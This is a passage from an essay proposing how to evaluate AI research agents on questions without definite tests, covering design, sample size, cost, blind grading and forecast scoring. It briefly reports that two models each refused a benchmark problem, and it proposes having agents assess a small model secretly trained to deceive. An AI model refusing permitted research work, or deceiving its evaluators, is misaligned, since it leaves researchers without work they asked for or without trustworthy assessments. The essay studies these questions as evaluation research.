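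Another design would give the same question to some agents with the scoring rule and to others without it, as in *TasteVal*, and have human experts attempt both versions too. The questions would not need matching, because the subject and the difficulty of the underlying problem would be the same in both groups. This design works only for questions that have a scoring rule, so it can test the effect of not knowing the rule but not the effect of having no rule.

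Such a study would have to be large. If agents' true success rates were 60% on questions with a definite test and 40% on those without, researchers would need about 97 questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At the $3,000 of model use per question that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, this would cost about $580,000, not including chips or experts.

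Researchers should score the answers by later outcomes they specified in advance, such as whether other teams could reproduce a finding within a year or whether a training method still worked on a larger model. Where people have to grade the answers, they should receive those by agents and by humans mixed together, without knowing which is which. Researchers should also count refusals separately. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused one of the problems in *TasteVal*, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated these refusals as missing data. That makes sense when measuring skill, but a laboratory deciding whether to give an agent a question also needs to know whether the agent will work on it.

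The categories would also have to improve on simpler predictions. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance. Nearly all of those who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but they did not.

One can score such forecasts by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 30% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.09, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.36, so lower is better. If forecasts based on the categories scored no better on average than forecasts based only on how long a question takes people to answer, the categories would have no predictive value of their own.

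Even then, the test would leave out some of the most important questions. Later outcomes exist only for questions that somebody eventually manages to check, so the test's fuzzy questions would be easier to check than most. Researchers could include a version of D in which the agent assesses a small model that they have secretly trained to deceive, because they would know the answer, but they couldn't include the real question about the next model unless that model's behaviour later settled it. E may never have an outcome that all the parties accept as showing who was right.
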